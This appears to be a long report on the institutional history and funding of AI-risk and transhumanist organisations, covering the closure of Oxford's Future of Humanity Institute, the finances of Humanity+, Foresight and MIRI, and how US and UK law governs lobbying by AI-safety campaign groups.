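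Yet he admits that FHI invested too little in university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty. He also says it made serious mistakes in communication because it misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages, and that it kept the informal structure of a small group for too long. These admissions appear near the end of a long report written mostly with pride, but they deserve more weight than his complaints because he is criticising his own side.

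Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. In a slightly warmer statement to the student newspaper Cherwell, the university called the decision difficult. It acknowledged FHI's contribution to its field in both statements but did not explain what was wrong with the existing structure.

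Ough interviewed many former staff for his article and a longer version in a book. The university responded to his detailed questions with the statement it had already published, and the faculty chair declined to comment. His account therefore relies mostly on people from FHI, though it is unflattering to them.

The faculty complaints that Ough reports were mostly small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filing risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. None of this would close an institute by itself, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

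Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, made a similar point when he resigned in August 2021. He wrote to Bostrom, praising his intellectual leadership but calling him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought it was well meant but said it "set us back administratively by about a year".

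FHI also tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to press the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the university reacted badly. A donor that important could probably have changed an independent think tank's plans with one conversation, but Oxford had many other sources of income, and its officials may have resented a funder telling them how to run a faculty.

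A more general explanation is that the faculty and the institute had different priorities. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI had become larger than the faculty that housed it and drew more money and attention. A philosopher in the faculty could reasonably ask why its administrators should spend time on biosecurity researchers and machine-learning engineers. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) also quotes Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, who thought much of the research poor and Bostrom's leadership autocratic. If some of the faculty agreed with her, the dispute was partly about academic quality, but no public document shows that they did.

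Outsiders often attribute the closure instead to the controversy over an old email by Bostrom. In January 2023 he learned that someone was searching the archive of an old transhumanist mailing list, and he published one of his own messages from it with an apology. He had written in 1996, at the age of 23, that he believed Black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he repudiated the message entirely. He also wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care caused some differences in ability, and left the question of whether genes played any part to others. Critics such as Émile Torres took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Some FHI staff also disliked the apology.

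During its investigation, Oxford suspended Bostrom and forbade him to contact his colleagues. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. The press nevertheless connected the affair with the closure. Cherwell mentioned the affair alongside the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist whose business had collapsed in late 2022.

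Neither the email nor Bankman-Fried's fall can have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public and about two years before his fall. They may still have affected the closure. For more than half of 2023, when FHI most needed someone to negotiate, its director was not allowed to speak for it. According to Ough's sources, the university refused to discuss the institute's future with anyone else. The decision on contracts came within a few months of Bostrom's return. Bostrom says he asked whether the email had played a part and the university told him it had not. Oxford has not contradicted him, but it has said little about any of these events.

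According to Bostrom, Oxford's stated reason was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. This is plausible, since a small faculty had taken on an institute bigger than itself, perhaps without much overhead funding to manage it. But if capacity was the only problem, it is odd that the university did not use some of FHI's unspent money to hire administrators. The terms of the grant may have prevented this, or perhaps nobody wanted to save the institute by then.

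The evidence best supports an account with several causes. FHI outgrew its host, neglected the relationship and irritated people whose cooperation it needed, and the faculty responded with restrictions that made recovery very unlikely. FHI then lost its director over the email at the worst moment. The subject was probably not the problem, since within four months of the closure Oxford announced a new laboratory for big-picture thinking about AI in the same faculty.

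The most important fact in the dispute is why the freeze began in 2020, and nobody outside Oxford can say. It is not even clear who imposed it. FHI attributes it to the faculty in its notice, while Ough writes that the university was responsible. The minutes of the committees that made the decision would help, as would any record of FHI or a donor offering to pay for more administrators and of the faculty's reply. A refused offer would suggest hostility, while a series of unanswered requests for FHI to follow the rules would be evidence against it. British universities are subject to freedom-of-information law, so some of these papers may yet be released.

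FHI could have left Oxford, as GovAI did, but its staff valued the connection with the university and were reluctant to become independent. In a 2019 exercise on threats to the institute's survival, many of them named administrative trouble, and some specifically named a hiring freeze. They later discussed handing management to a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics or becoming independent. They suspected the philosophers of blocking the move to physics, though Ough reports no proof. Bostrom has since said he wishes he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

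### Other centres, other hosts

Writing in 2024, Ough could point to the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which had fared better under the same faculty. Founded in 2018, GPI also studied the long-term future and depended on effective altruist money, but it operated more like an ordinary department. Its staff published in leading philosophy and economics journals, and its trainees went on to doctoral programmes at universities such as Stanford and MIT. Its founding director was Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher. Her successor, the economist Eva Vivalt, was on leave from the University of Toronto but still went back there to teach (Vivalt, in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*).

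The comparison seemed to show that Oxford could accommodate an institute of this kind if it followed academic conventions. But the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) also closed, at the end of July 2025, so its survival can no longer be cited as evidence against FHI's complaints about Oxford. The closure doesn't prove that those complaints were justified, either. GPI's website gives no reason for it, and money, departures or a decision by the university could each explain it.

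| Centre | Host | Began | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford | 2005 | Closed April 2024 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge | 2012 | Still at Cambridge |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Cambridge, with partners elsewhere | 2016 | Still at Cambridge |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | University of California, Berkeley | 2016 | Still at Berkeley |
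| AI Now Institute | New York University | 2017 | Left; now independent |
| Global Priorities Institute | Oxford | 2018 | Closed July 2025 |

The two Cambridge centres are the organisations most closely related to FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh was FHI's administrator when he helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and he became its first executive director. FHI also took part in the Leverhulme Centre, which has a broader remit that includes the ethics and cultural history of AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh now directs a programme on advanced AI that the two centres share, according to *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. Because the programme is shared, its work does not depend on one centre's funding or standing with a single department.

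The Center for Human-Compatible AI formed around Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. It studies how to build machines that pursue what people want while remaining unsure what that is. Most of its researchers work in the same discipline as their host department and publish at conferences their colleagues respect. FHI's work did not fit its faculty in this way. But the Berkeley centre has less freedom to choose its topics, and would have been an unlikely place to write about interstellar colonisation.

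AI Now started at New York University under the researchers Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker. It has concentrated on present harms, such as discrimination and surveillance, and on the power of large technology companies, so it is not strictly an AI-risk organisation. It later left the university and became an independent policy institute. Like GovAI, it spent much of its effort on policy advice and argument, for which it had little use for a university's laboratories and degrees.

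Six centres are too few to separate the effect of the host from the effects of the director, the funding or the subject. Both Oxford centres have closed and both Cambridge centres survive, which may reflect the universities or chance. Fitting in well with the surrounding department seems to help, but GPI fitted in fairly well and still closed.

### Paying the bills from outside

A centre can avoid some of its university's procedures without leaving the university by asking an outside charity to pay for things. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which is not part of UC Berkeley despite its name, exists largely for this purpose. It agrees to support a research group and raises money from donors. When the group needs a computer, a flight for a visitor or a few months of a programmer's time, the charity pays the supplier or employs the programmer directly. The researchers stay on the university's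 payroll, but the purchases don't go through the university's accounts.

Speed is usually the main attraction, since a small charity can approve an invoice in days. The donation also avoids the university's overhead, although somebody must cover the charity's own running costs. The arrangement suited Kulveit's forecasting project, which needed outside engineers quickly and had a willing donor.

Funders can also split their support between a university and a charity. Open Philanthropy supported GPI's running costs with two grants totalling £2.4 million, paid through both Oxford and the charity Effective Ventures Foundation. The university can then handle salaries and academic posts while the charity handles anything that needs to be done faster.

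University administrators may see this arrangement as a way round rules that exist for good reasons. Procurement checks prevent fraud, and the risk assessments that annoyed FHI's staff help to establish who is responsible if a traveller is hurt. If an outside body pays for a visitor's trip, the university may not know about the visitor until something goes wrong. The university also receives less money for a centre that still occupies its rooms. An outside charity can pay for almost anything, but only the university can appoint a lecturer, admit a doctoral student or renew a contract that a faculty has decided to end.

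## How did transhumanist societies organise themselves, and what became of them?

A membership society can start without a university or a large donor. Members usually pay a small annual fee and elect a board from their own ranks. Those who live near each other form chapters and hold meetings. The board publishes a journal, arranges conferences and agrees a declaration of shared beliefs, so that newcomers know what they are joining. Volunteers do nearly all of this work. Such a society can survive for years on very little money, but it can seldom pay anyone to do the jobs that volunteers don't want.

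The two best-known transhumanist societies were the Extropy Institute, which closed in 2006, and the World Transhumanist Association, which still exists as Humanity+ but has no employees. The Foresight Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) came out of the same circles. Both relied on donors and now spend millions of dollars a year.

### The Extropy Institute

In 1988 Max More, a British philosopher, and Tom Bell, a fellow student at the University of Southern California, started a magazine called *Extropy*. The title was their word for the opposite of entropy, meaning growing order, intelligence and vitality. They set up the Extropy Institute in 1990, according to its *Next Steps* (2006). The institute held five conferences and published More's *Principles of Extropy* as its declaration. Its email list probably mattered more than either, because it put enthusiasts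 across the US and Europe in touch. The message for which Bostrom apologised in 2023 came from this list.

The political theorists Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier, in *Cosmos-Politanism*, trace More's politics to Nietzsche, the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand. More thought the free market coordinated people better than any government could, and he distrusted all formal political organisations, including libertarian parties. Some contributors would have accepted a minimal state, but most wanted private companies to take over even policing and defence. Tom Bell proposed a settlement in international waters, called Extropia, where people could live by contract alone. The institute itself took no official political position. *Extropy Institute Closes*, in the magazine *Reason*, noted that it nevertheless attracted many libertarians.

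In the spring of 2006, the board voted unanimously to close the institute. Its president, Natasha Vita-More, told members on 3 May that its mission was "essentially completed". The website would become a library, and supporters would promote the proactionary principle, Max More's proposal that people should weigh what they would lose by forgoing a technology as well as its risks.

A former board member gave a less flattering reason in a report for the Lifeboat Foundation, which campaigns on existential risks. He agreed that the institute had done what it set out to do, but added that it had "little financial support" and was ahead of its time. *Chapter's End* (2006), on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, treated the announcement as official confirmation of something that had already happened. This seems fair, because the institute had not held one of its main conferences since 2001. By 2006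 transhumanists also had another society to join.

### The World Transhumanist Association

Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in 1998. Bell and Taillandier describe its founders as a group of Extropians who wanted, among other things, to make room for a wider range of political views. They also wanted academics to take transhumanism seriously. The association soon had a journal and a long list of frequently asked questions, which Bostrom edited. Its *Transhumanist Declaration* committed it to the well-being of all sentient beings, including any future artificial minds, and stated that transhumanism supported no particular political party or platform.

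The association was more of a federation than the Extropy Institute had been. At one point it had nearly two dozen local groups, some still forming, and a dozen affiliated independent societies in the US, Europe, South America and Asia, according to SourceWatch's *Humanity+*. It adopted a constitution and elected officers. Its secretary, the sociologist James Hughes, announced them in January 2002 in *WTA Officers and Membership*. Bostrom chaired the board, which included Pearce; Anders Sandberg, who later wrote FHI's history; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the organisation that became MIRI. Hughes said he posted the list partly because some people kept mistaking his opinions for the association's.

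Hughes was well to the left of most Extropians. In his conference paper *The Politics of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2001) wrote that the movement had grown out of a "white, male, affluent, American Internet culture" and had generally shared that culture's militant libertarianism. He saw the WTA as the start of something broader. He later argued that transhumanist ideas had belonged to the political left until the Extropy Institute tied them to libertarianism (Hughes, 2006). Bell and Taillandier's history partly supports this claim, since the British scientists J.B.S. Haldane and J.D. Bernal, whom they treat as founders of modern transhumanism, were socialists.

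In practice, transhumanists disagreed about what governments should do. Libertarians wanted them to let people alter their bodies and minds freely and let the market supply the means. Hughes thought democratic governments should regulate these technologies for safety and make them available to people who could not afford them. Bostrom took a similar view, favouring subsidies for enhancements that benefited society and bans on harmful ones. *Trans-Human Expressway*, a review of Hughes's book *Citizen Cyborg* in the libertarian magazine Reason, called the book "remarkably interesting yet wrongheaded".

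The association's elected board made it vulnerable to this quarrel, because whichever faction recruited more voters could take it over. In 2004 Hughes became its executive director, and he and Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank for what they called technoprogressive ideas. The IEET had fellows and a board but no mass membership that could vote its leaders out. In November 2006 Hughes stepped down as the association's director, mainly to spend more time on the think tank, according to the blog post *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006). Giulio Prisco and then James Clement succeeded him within a year.

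The association began calling itself Humanity+ in 2008. Hughes, who was on the losing side, later wrote that libertarians, together with people who expected superintelligent machines soon, campaigned for control of the board in 2009 and pushed out the left. Fight Aging!'s *Humanity+ Board Elections Open* described the changed board more favourably, as "perhaps more energetic" and better suited to the organisation's work. Without the vote totals, it is hard to tell whether the members had changed their minds or one faction had organised better. The split was never complete, since David Wood, a British futurist, was secretary of Humanity+ and treasurer of IEET at the same time.

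### What Humanity+ and IEET do now

Vita-More, who closed the Extropy Institute, now runs Humanity+, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel is its chairman. US tax returns, which the news organisation ProPublica publishes in *Humanity Plus Inc*, show that Humanity+'s income rose from $27,000 in the year to June 2021 to $293,000 two years later, then fell to $36,000 and rose again to $263,000 in the year to June 2025. It ended that year with $12,943. Its officers received no pay in the last three years on record, and Vita-More's highest salary before that was $16,500.

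Single grants explain most of the jumps in income. Imperigo's *Humanity Plus Inc*, a summary of tax data, lists three grants of between $200,000 and $226,000 since 2019. If they arrived in the years when income peaked, they made up between half and three quarters of income in those years. Two are labelled "international development", and Humanity+ has supported a longevity conference in South Africa and coding education in Ethiopia, according to Cause IQ's *Humanity Plus*. It also holds online classes. The accounts suggest that much of the money went to such projects and left the society about as poor as before.

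Humanity+, which once had chapters on several continents, receives very little money from its members. In some years it filed a shorter tax form with a separate line for dues. ProPublica does not display that line, but subtracting the other kinds of income from the total leaves about $9,000 in 2020, $12,000 in 2021 and $11,000 in 2024. Even if members paid only $50 each, that would mean roughly 200 people.

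IEET was poorer still for most of its history. ProPublica's *Institute For Ethics And Emerging Technologies Inc* shows that it took in less than $50,000 a year from 2011 to 2019. It then received larger gifts, which made up most of the $615,000 it took in during 2024, and by the end of 2025 it had about $900,000. It spends less than $200,000 a year, and Hughes still works for it without pay. Since 2023 it has filed its returns as a private foundation, a category for charities that get too little of their money from the general public.

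### The Foresight Institute

Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, according to its *About* page. Drexler had just published a book on nanotechnology, the idea of building machines atom by atom, and the institute's first purpose was to prepare the public for this technology. It organised conferences and prizes for researchers but was never mainly a membership body.

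For years the Foresight Institute was hardly richer than Humanity+. Its income was $137,000 in 2010 and $173,000 in 2015, according to ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*, and in 2013 it paid only one officer, Peterson, who received $10,000. Its income began to grow around 2020 and reached $1.6 million in 2021, $3.6 million in 2023 and $9.4 million in 2024, mostly from contributions. Foresight now gives grants, fellowships and prizes and holds workshops on several technologies, including AI safety, and it has a manager for an AI centre in Berlin. In 2024 it paid its chief executive, Allison Duettmann, $276,000.

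Foresight probably grew more easily because it had stopped asking people to agree with a doctrine. A donor who cares about AI safety can pay for a workshop on it without taking a view on whether nanotechnology will transform the world or whether people should live for centuries. Foresight spent only $3.7 million of its 2024 income, so some of the money may have been for grants in later years.

### MIRI: from building superintelligence to opposing it

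Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, when he was about 20. He wanted to build an AI that could improve itself until it was far more intelligent than people, and he expected this to be good for everyone. He soon concluded that great intelligence would not by itself make a machine benevolent. By 2005 the institute had turned to the risks of advanced AI, according to Surf Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI (2025) describes its work from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research into building such machines without catastrophe, which leaves out this early change of mind.

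The institute somewhat resembled the societies in its first decade, when it ran a popular annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2011 programme fees brought in $282,000, or 30% of its income. It sold the conference in 2012 and took its present name in 2013, when programme fees came to just $1,203. From then on it was a research charity funded almost entirely by gifts. Its researchers worked on the mathematics of how a highly capable machine might reason and make decisions, aiming to ensure that the machine's goals stayed compatible with human ones.

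Many of its supporters were individuals. Its summer 2015 fundraiser brought in $631,957 from 263 donors (Nate Soares, *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, 2015). Larger gifts followed, some from people who had made money in cryptocurrency. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
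|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2013 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 2017 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 7.6 |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| 2021 | 25.6 | 6.8 | 29.6 |
| 2022 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 23.8 |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 15.2 |

The money from 2021 let MIRI go without a fundraiser for years, even as it changed direction again. It was living on its reserves, which allowed it to pay Yudkowsky about $600,000 in 2024, slightly more than it received in contributions that year.

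Donors have had trouble judging what the research achieved. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new work private, for fear of helping others build dangerous AI. During the 2025 fundraiser a reader asked for at least a rough list of past projects and their costs. A staff member replied that secrecy was not the main reason MIRI had no exhaustive list of outputs and budgets, and that it published some of its outputs (MIRI). The staff member gave a reasonable defence of MIRI's motives but did not provide the list.

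MIRI's next change of aim became public in 2024. Harlan Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, explained that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving the technical problem in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. Malo Bourgon, who had managed its operations, replaced Soares as chief executive, and Soares became president. MIRI hired people for communications and policy and kept only a small amount of technical research.

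Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. It became a bestseller but has cost MIRI far more than it earned. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman, held the book up in the House in January 2026. MIRI reports that several members of Congress told its staff the book had influenced their thinking, but concedes that it is too early to judge the effect.

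MIRI, the charity Yudkowsky set up to build a superintelligence, therefore now campaigns to stop anyone from building one, but it has not entirely given up transhumanism. In a note to its 2024 strategy, it recorded that Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer people to enhance human intelligence first and leave the technical problem to the smarter humans.

MIRI did not know whether its old donors would pay for the new work. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserve and to spend about $8 million in 2026. It set out to raise $6 million and raised $3.4 million, including a $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large AI-risk funder. About 350 people gave the rest, with 62% of it coming from the 155 who had given before. Many old supporters evidently accepted the change, although MIRI has not published how many stopped giving.

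Two gifts then made the shortfall unimportant. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants, gave $10 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), these gifts and the fundraiser roughly tripled its reserves. With the expected $10 million, they total about $26 million, enough to cover more than three years of the planned budget.

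In mid-2026 MIRI launched AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis, and its governance researchers had six papers accepted at a conference (MIRI's *Announcing* (2026)). Its staff have also drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence, and have compiled Chinese officials' statements on AI governance to show that China might be willing to negotiate.

### Why the membership bodies stayed small

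| Organisation | Income, 2017 | Income, 2024 | Latest net assets | Highest-paid officer, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity+ (years to June) | $297,000 | $36,000 | $13,000 | Nobody paid |
| IEET | Under $50,000 | $615,000 | $900,000 | $24,000 |
| Foresight Institute | $455,000 | $9.4 million | $8.9 million | $276,000 |
| MIRI | $5.9 million | $1.5 million | $15.2 million | $600,000 |

Reliance on volunteers does not explain why some groups attracted money and others didn't. Foresight had almost no payroll in 2013 and grew anyway, while IEET has had the money to hire people for several years and has mostly chosen not to. Unpaid labour may still keep a small group small, because volunteers have jobs and families, and nobody can make them finish a grant application.

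Breadth of aims is a weaker explanation. Humanity+ covers life extension, brain enhancement, AI and African education, so donors might be unsure what their money would fund. But Foresight's interests are almost as broad, and it has grown faster than any of the others since 2020. Foresight does divide its work into programmes with their own staff and budgets. Humanity+ has no employees, so it could hardly do the same.

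Transhumanism also had a bad reputation. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama called it the world's most dangerous idea, and critics associated it with eugenics. Foresight and MIRI avoided the word in their names, and MIRI dropped "Singularity" from its own. Bostrom's career is the nearest thing to a test of whether this reputation put donors off. In 2007 he was chairing the WTA and directing FHI at Oxford, with similar interests in both posts, but only FHI went on to attract grants of millions of pounds. Donors were evidently willing to fund his ideas. They may have preferred Oxford's reputation to the association's, or just preferred salaried researchers to a club, and we can't tell which from his case alone.

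The records best support a lack of large donors as the reason these societies declined. Moskovitz's single gift to MIRI was more than five times the total that about 350 people had given in its most successful fundraiser, and all of Humanity+'s good years seem to have depended on one grant. Dues never came close to paying one salary. The Extropy Institute's former board member also blamed a lack of money, but without the institute's accounts nobody can check how little it had.

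Elections may partly explain why large donors avoided the societies. A donor who gives several million dollars wants some assurance that the recipient will still be doing the same work in three years, and a society whose members can replace the board cannot promise that. MIRI changed its aims more drastically than the WTA ever did, but its founder stayed throughout, and donors could talk to him before they gave. IEET's experience suggests that elections mattered only so much, because it had no voting members and still operated on less than $50,000 a year for most of the 2010s.

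## How do AI-risk campaign groups work within the law on lobbying and elections?

Campaign groups need legislators, ministers or voters to act, whereas the transhumanist societies could simply publish a declaration. US law treats each kind of persuasion differently, so several of the larger American groups have become sets of related legal entities, with a charity for education, a 501(c)(4) organisation for lobbying and sometimes a super PAC for elections. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

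### How much a charity may lobby

US law bars charities from "substantial" lobbying but sets no figure for how much is substantial. A charity that wants a clearer rule can file a short form to have the IRS judge its lobbying by how much it spends. The limit then depends on the charity's exempt-purpose spending, roughly everything it spends on its charitable work. Under the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, the permitted share falls as that spending rises.

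| Exempt-purpose spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Allowance for a charity spending $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| The rest | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total | At most $1 million | $250,000 |

A charity reaches the $1 million ceiling when it spends $17 million a year. It may use no more than a quarter of its allowance for appeals that ask the public to influence legislation, according to MultiState, a firm that follows American state legislatures, so the charity in the table could spend up to $62,500 on them.

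The scale lets small charities spend a larger share of their budgets on lobbying than large ones. A charity spending $2 million a year may use 12.5% of it for lobbying, while one spending $45 million may use about 2%. MIRI, which planned to spend about $8 million in 2026, could spend up to $550,000 on lobbying if it chose this test. A charity that exceeds its limit in one year pays a tax of 25% of the excess, so a $50,000 overrun costs $12,500. If it lobbies excessively over a four-year period, it may lose its tax exemption and owe tax on all its income for those years.

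The limit on lobbying covers only attempts to influence legislation, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. Asking a senator to vote for a bill counts as lobbying, and an advertisement telling readers to phone the senator about it counts as a public appeal. The limit doesn't cover a report arguing that advanced AI could escape human control, or advice to a government agency about its own rules. An AI-risk charity can therefore spend millions of dollars warning people about AI without using any of its allowance, provided it doesn't tell them which bill to support.

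### Why campaigners run linked bodies

A 501(c)(4) has no such ceiling on lobbying. It may also campaign in elections, as long as campaigning and any other work outside its exempt purpose do not together become its primary activity. The Congressional Research Service notes that such a group can owe tax on some of its political spending, but the taxable amount is capped at its net investment income. A group that spends donations as they arrive and holds few investments therefore owes very little.

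Donors to a 501(c)(4) get no tax deduction, and many foundations cannot or will not give to one. A campaign that also runs a charity can accept tax-deductible gifts and foundation grants, and still lobby beyond the charity's limit through the 501(c)(4). The two may share an office and staff, but they must keep separate accounts, and the 501(c)(4) must pay its share of the costs so that tax-deductible gifts don't subsidise unlimited lobbying.

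| | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Social welfare group, 501(c)(4) | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax deduction for donors | Yes | No | No |
| Lobbying | Limited | Unlimited | Not its purpose |
| Election campaigning | Forbidden | Allowed if not the primary activity | Unlimited, if independent of candidates |
| Public list of donors | Generally not required | Generally not required | Required |

The disclosure rule in the last row has a large gap. A super PAC must name its donors, but if a 501(c)(4) gives it money, the filing lists the 501(c)(4) and not that group's own donors.

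British law limits a charity's campaigning according to the charity's purpose rather than by a percentage. A charity in England and Wales may temporarily put most of its resources into campaigning for a law that would further its purpose. A charity that protects people from dangerous technology could therefore press for an AI safety bill without calculating how much campaigning it is allowed. However, a body set up solely to get that bill passed could not register as a charity.

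Britain regulates lobbying more loosely than the United States does, but elections far more strictly. British campaigners must register with the Electoral Commission once their spending passes a modest threshold. The law also caps what they may spend before a general election, so nobody could legally run a super PAC on the American scale in Britain.

### Persuading officials and recruiting the public

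The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, tries to influence both officials and the public, and has the money to do so. It is best known for a March 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. It also makes grants to other groups. It has hired the law firm Dentons for its work on Congress, and its US lobbying filings total about $450,000 up to March 2026, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. It also has a 501(c)(4) arm, which Longterm Wiki's *About us* lists as Future of Life Action and Research.

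FLI owes its freedom mostly to one gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million without conditions. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* puts its 2023 income at $624,714, of which one person gave $600,000, and Buterin's money covered most of the rest of its spending. Elon Musk paid for FLI's first programme of academic grants early on, and it has since received more than 1,500 donations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*.

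By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Audited Financial Statements* record $45.2 million in unrestricted contributions, although the institute says it did little fundraising that year and covered its deficit from funds that function as an endowment. The institute's own assets at the end of the year were only $5.7 million, so the endowment must be held elsewhere. Most likely a related body holds what remains of Buterin's gift and passes some of it on each year. If so, the $45.2 million is largely old money and is little evidence of whether new donors support the institute.

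The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco is a research charity. In 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Its action fund is a separate 501(c)(4), supported by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among others. The fund mostly talks to officials about national security, which may interest senators who care about advanced chips reaching China but not about human extinction. It has asked for ways to verify where those chips are, and for more staff and money for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls.

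Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also concentrates on Washington. It wants officials to bring it any question about AI, so it covers present harms as well as the danger that AI could help someone build a biological weapon. It has both lobbyists and its own policy researchers. Open Philanthropy recommended a large grant to it. ARI's president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, also speaks for Public First, the election network that Anthropic supports.

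Sneha Revanur founded Encode as a youth movement while she was at school, and it later turned to legislation. It co-sponsored SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, and then helped to draft SB 53, a less strict law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage the risks. It has received a fairly large grant from FLI and a smaller one from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

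ControlAI, based in London, meets British MPs and peers privately to explain the risk of losing control of advanced AI, and asks them to publicly back binding regulation. More than a hundred had done so by the end of 2025. It also gives people a quick way to write to their representative, so MPs may hear from constituents as well as lobbyists.

PauseAI depends most heavily on recruiting the public. Its American branch had more than 15 local groups in 2025. They run information sessions and workshops on how to contact officials, and the branch counted over 100 meetings with policymakers. PauseAI wants a global treaty banning the development of AI more capable than humans until someone knows how to keep it safe.

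Groups that rely on private meetings need officials to invite them back, which encourages them to make modest requests. PauseAI can ask for more because it has less access to lose, but officials can ignore it more easily. Counts of meetings are as hard to interpret as CSET's count of briefings. None of these groups has published a comparison of the offices it visited with those it did not.

### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

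The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) spent about two years in Washington asking for much more than ARI did. Its model bill would have required developers of the most powerful AI systems to get a licence, required independent auditors to test those systems, and given the government emergency powers. CAIP held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings, which over 150 staff attended. Congressional offices accepted its changes to draft bills in three cases. CAIP ran out of money and closed in 2025.

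A former employee who wrote about the closure at first believed that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but decided this was too strong after talking to people who knew the funders. Several of those people blamed CAIP, saying it had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff also disagreed about how to pursue its aims, and two founding members left early. A funder could reasonably have refused to support CAIP for these reasons alone, though nobody the former employee consulted thought it had done more harm than good.

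The former employee still argues that funders hold advocates to a higher standard than researchers. The main funders employ about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy specialists, and may favour the kind of work they know. CAIP's director estimated that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. The former employee roughly estimated that direct advocacy received less than 3% of AI-safety money, with a plausible range of 1% to 15%. The range is wide because the estimate started from published grants, and political grants are the kind that funders are most likely to keep off their websites.

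Funders have a serious argument for being cautious about lobbying. Done clumsily, it can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that lasts for decades, whereas a poor research paper usually wastes only money. Some also worry that a weak group leaves officials with less patience for a better one. The former employee doubts this, because one congressman who spoke at a CAIP demonstration of AI dangers later attended other groups' events.

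Open Philanthropy's grant to ARI shows that it was willing to pay for lobbying. It may have disliked CAIP's management or thought CAIP's demands too ambitious, but the public evidence doesn't show which. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported CAIP several times, but no other large funder seems to have joined it. The complaint about scarce money also soon became outdated. MIRI has since received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz for work that is now mostly advocacy, and far larger sums went into the 2026 elections. However, CAIP specialised in drafting ambitious bills, which super PACs do not do.

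### OpenAI's subpoenas

In early August 2025, OpenAI served two subpoenas on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally (Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). A sheriff's deputy brought them to his home. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas that year. Most had objected to its plan to change from a charity-controlled company into a more conventional business.

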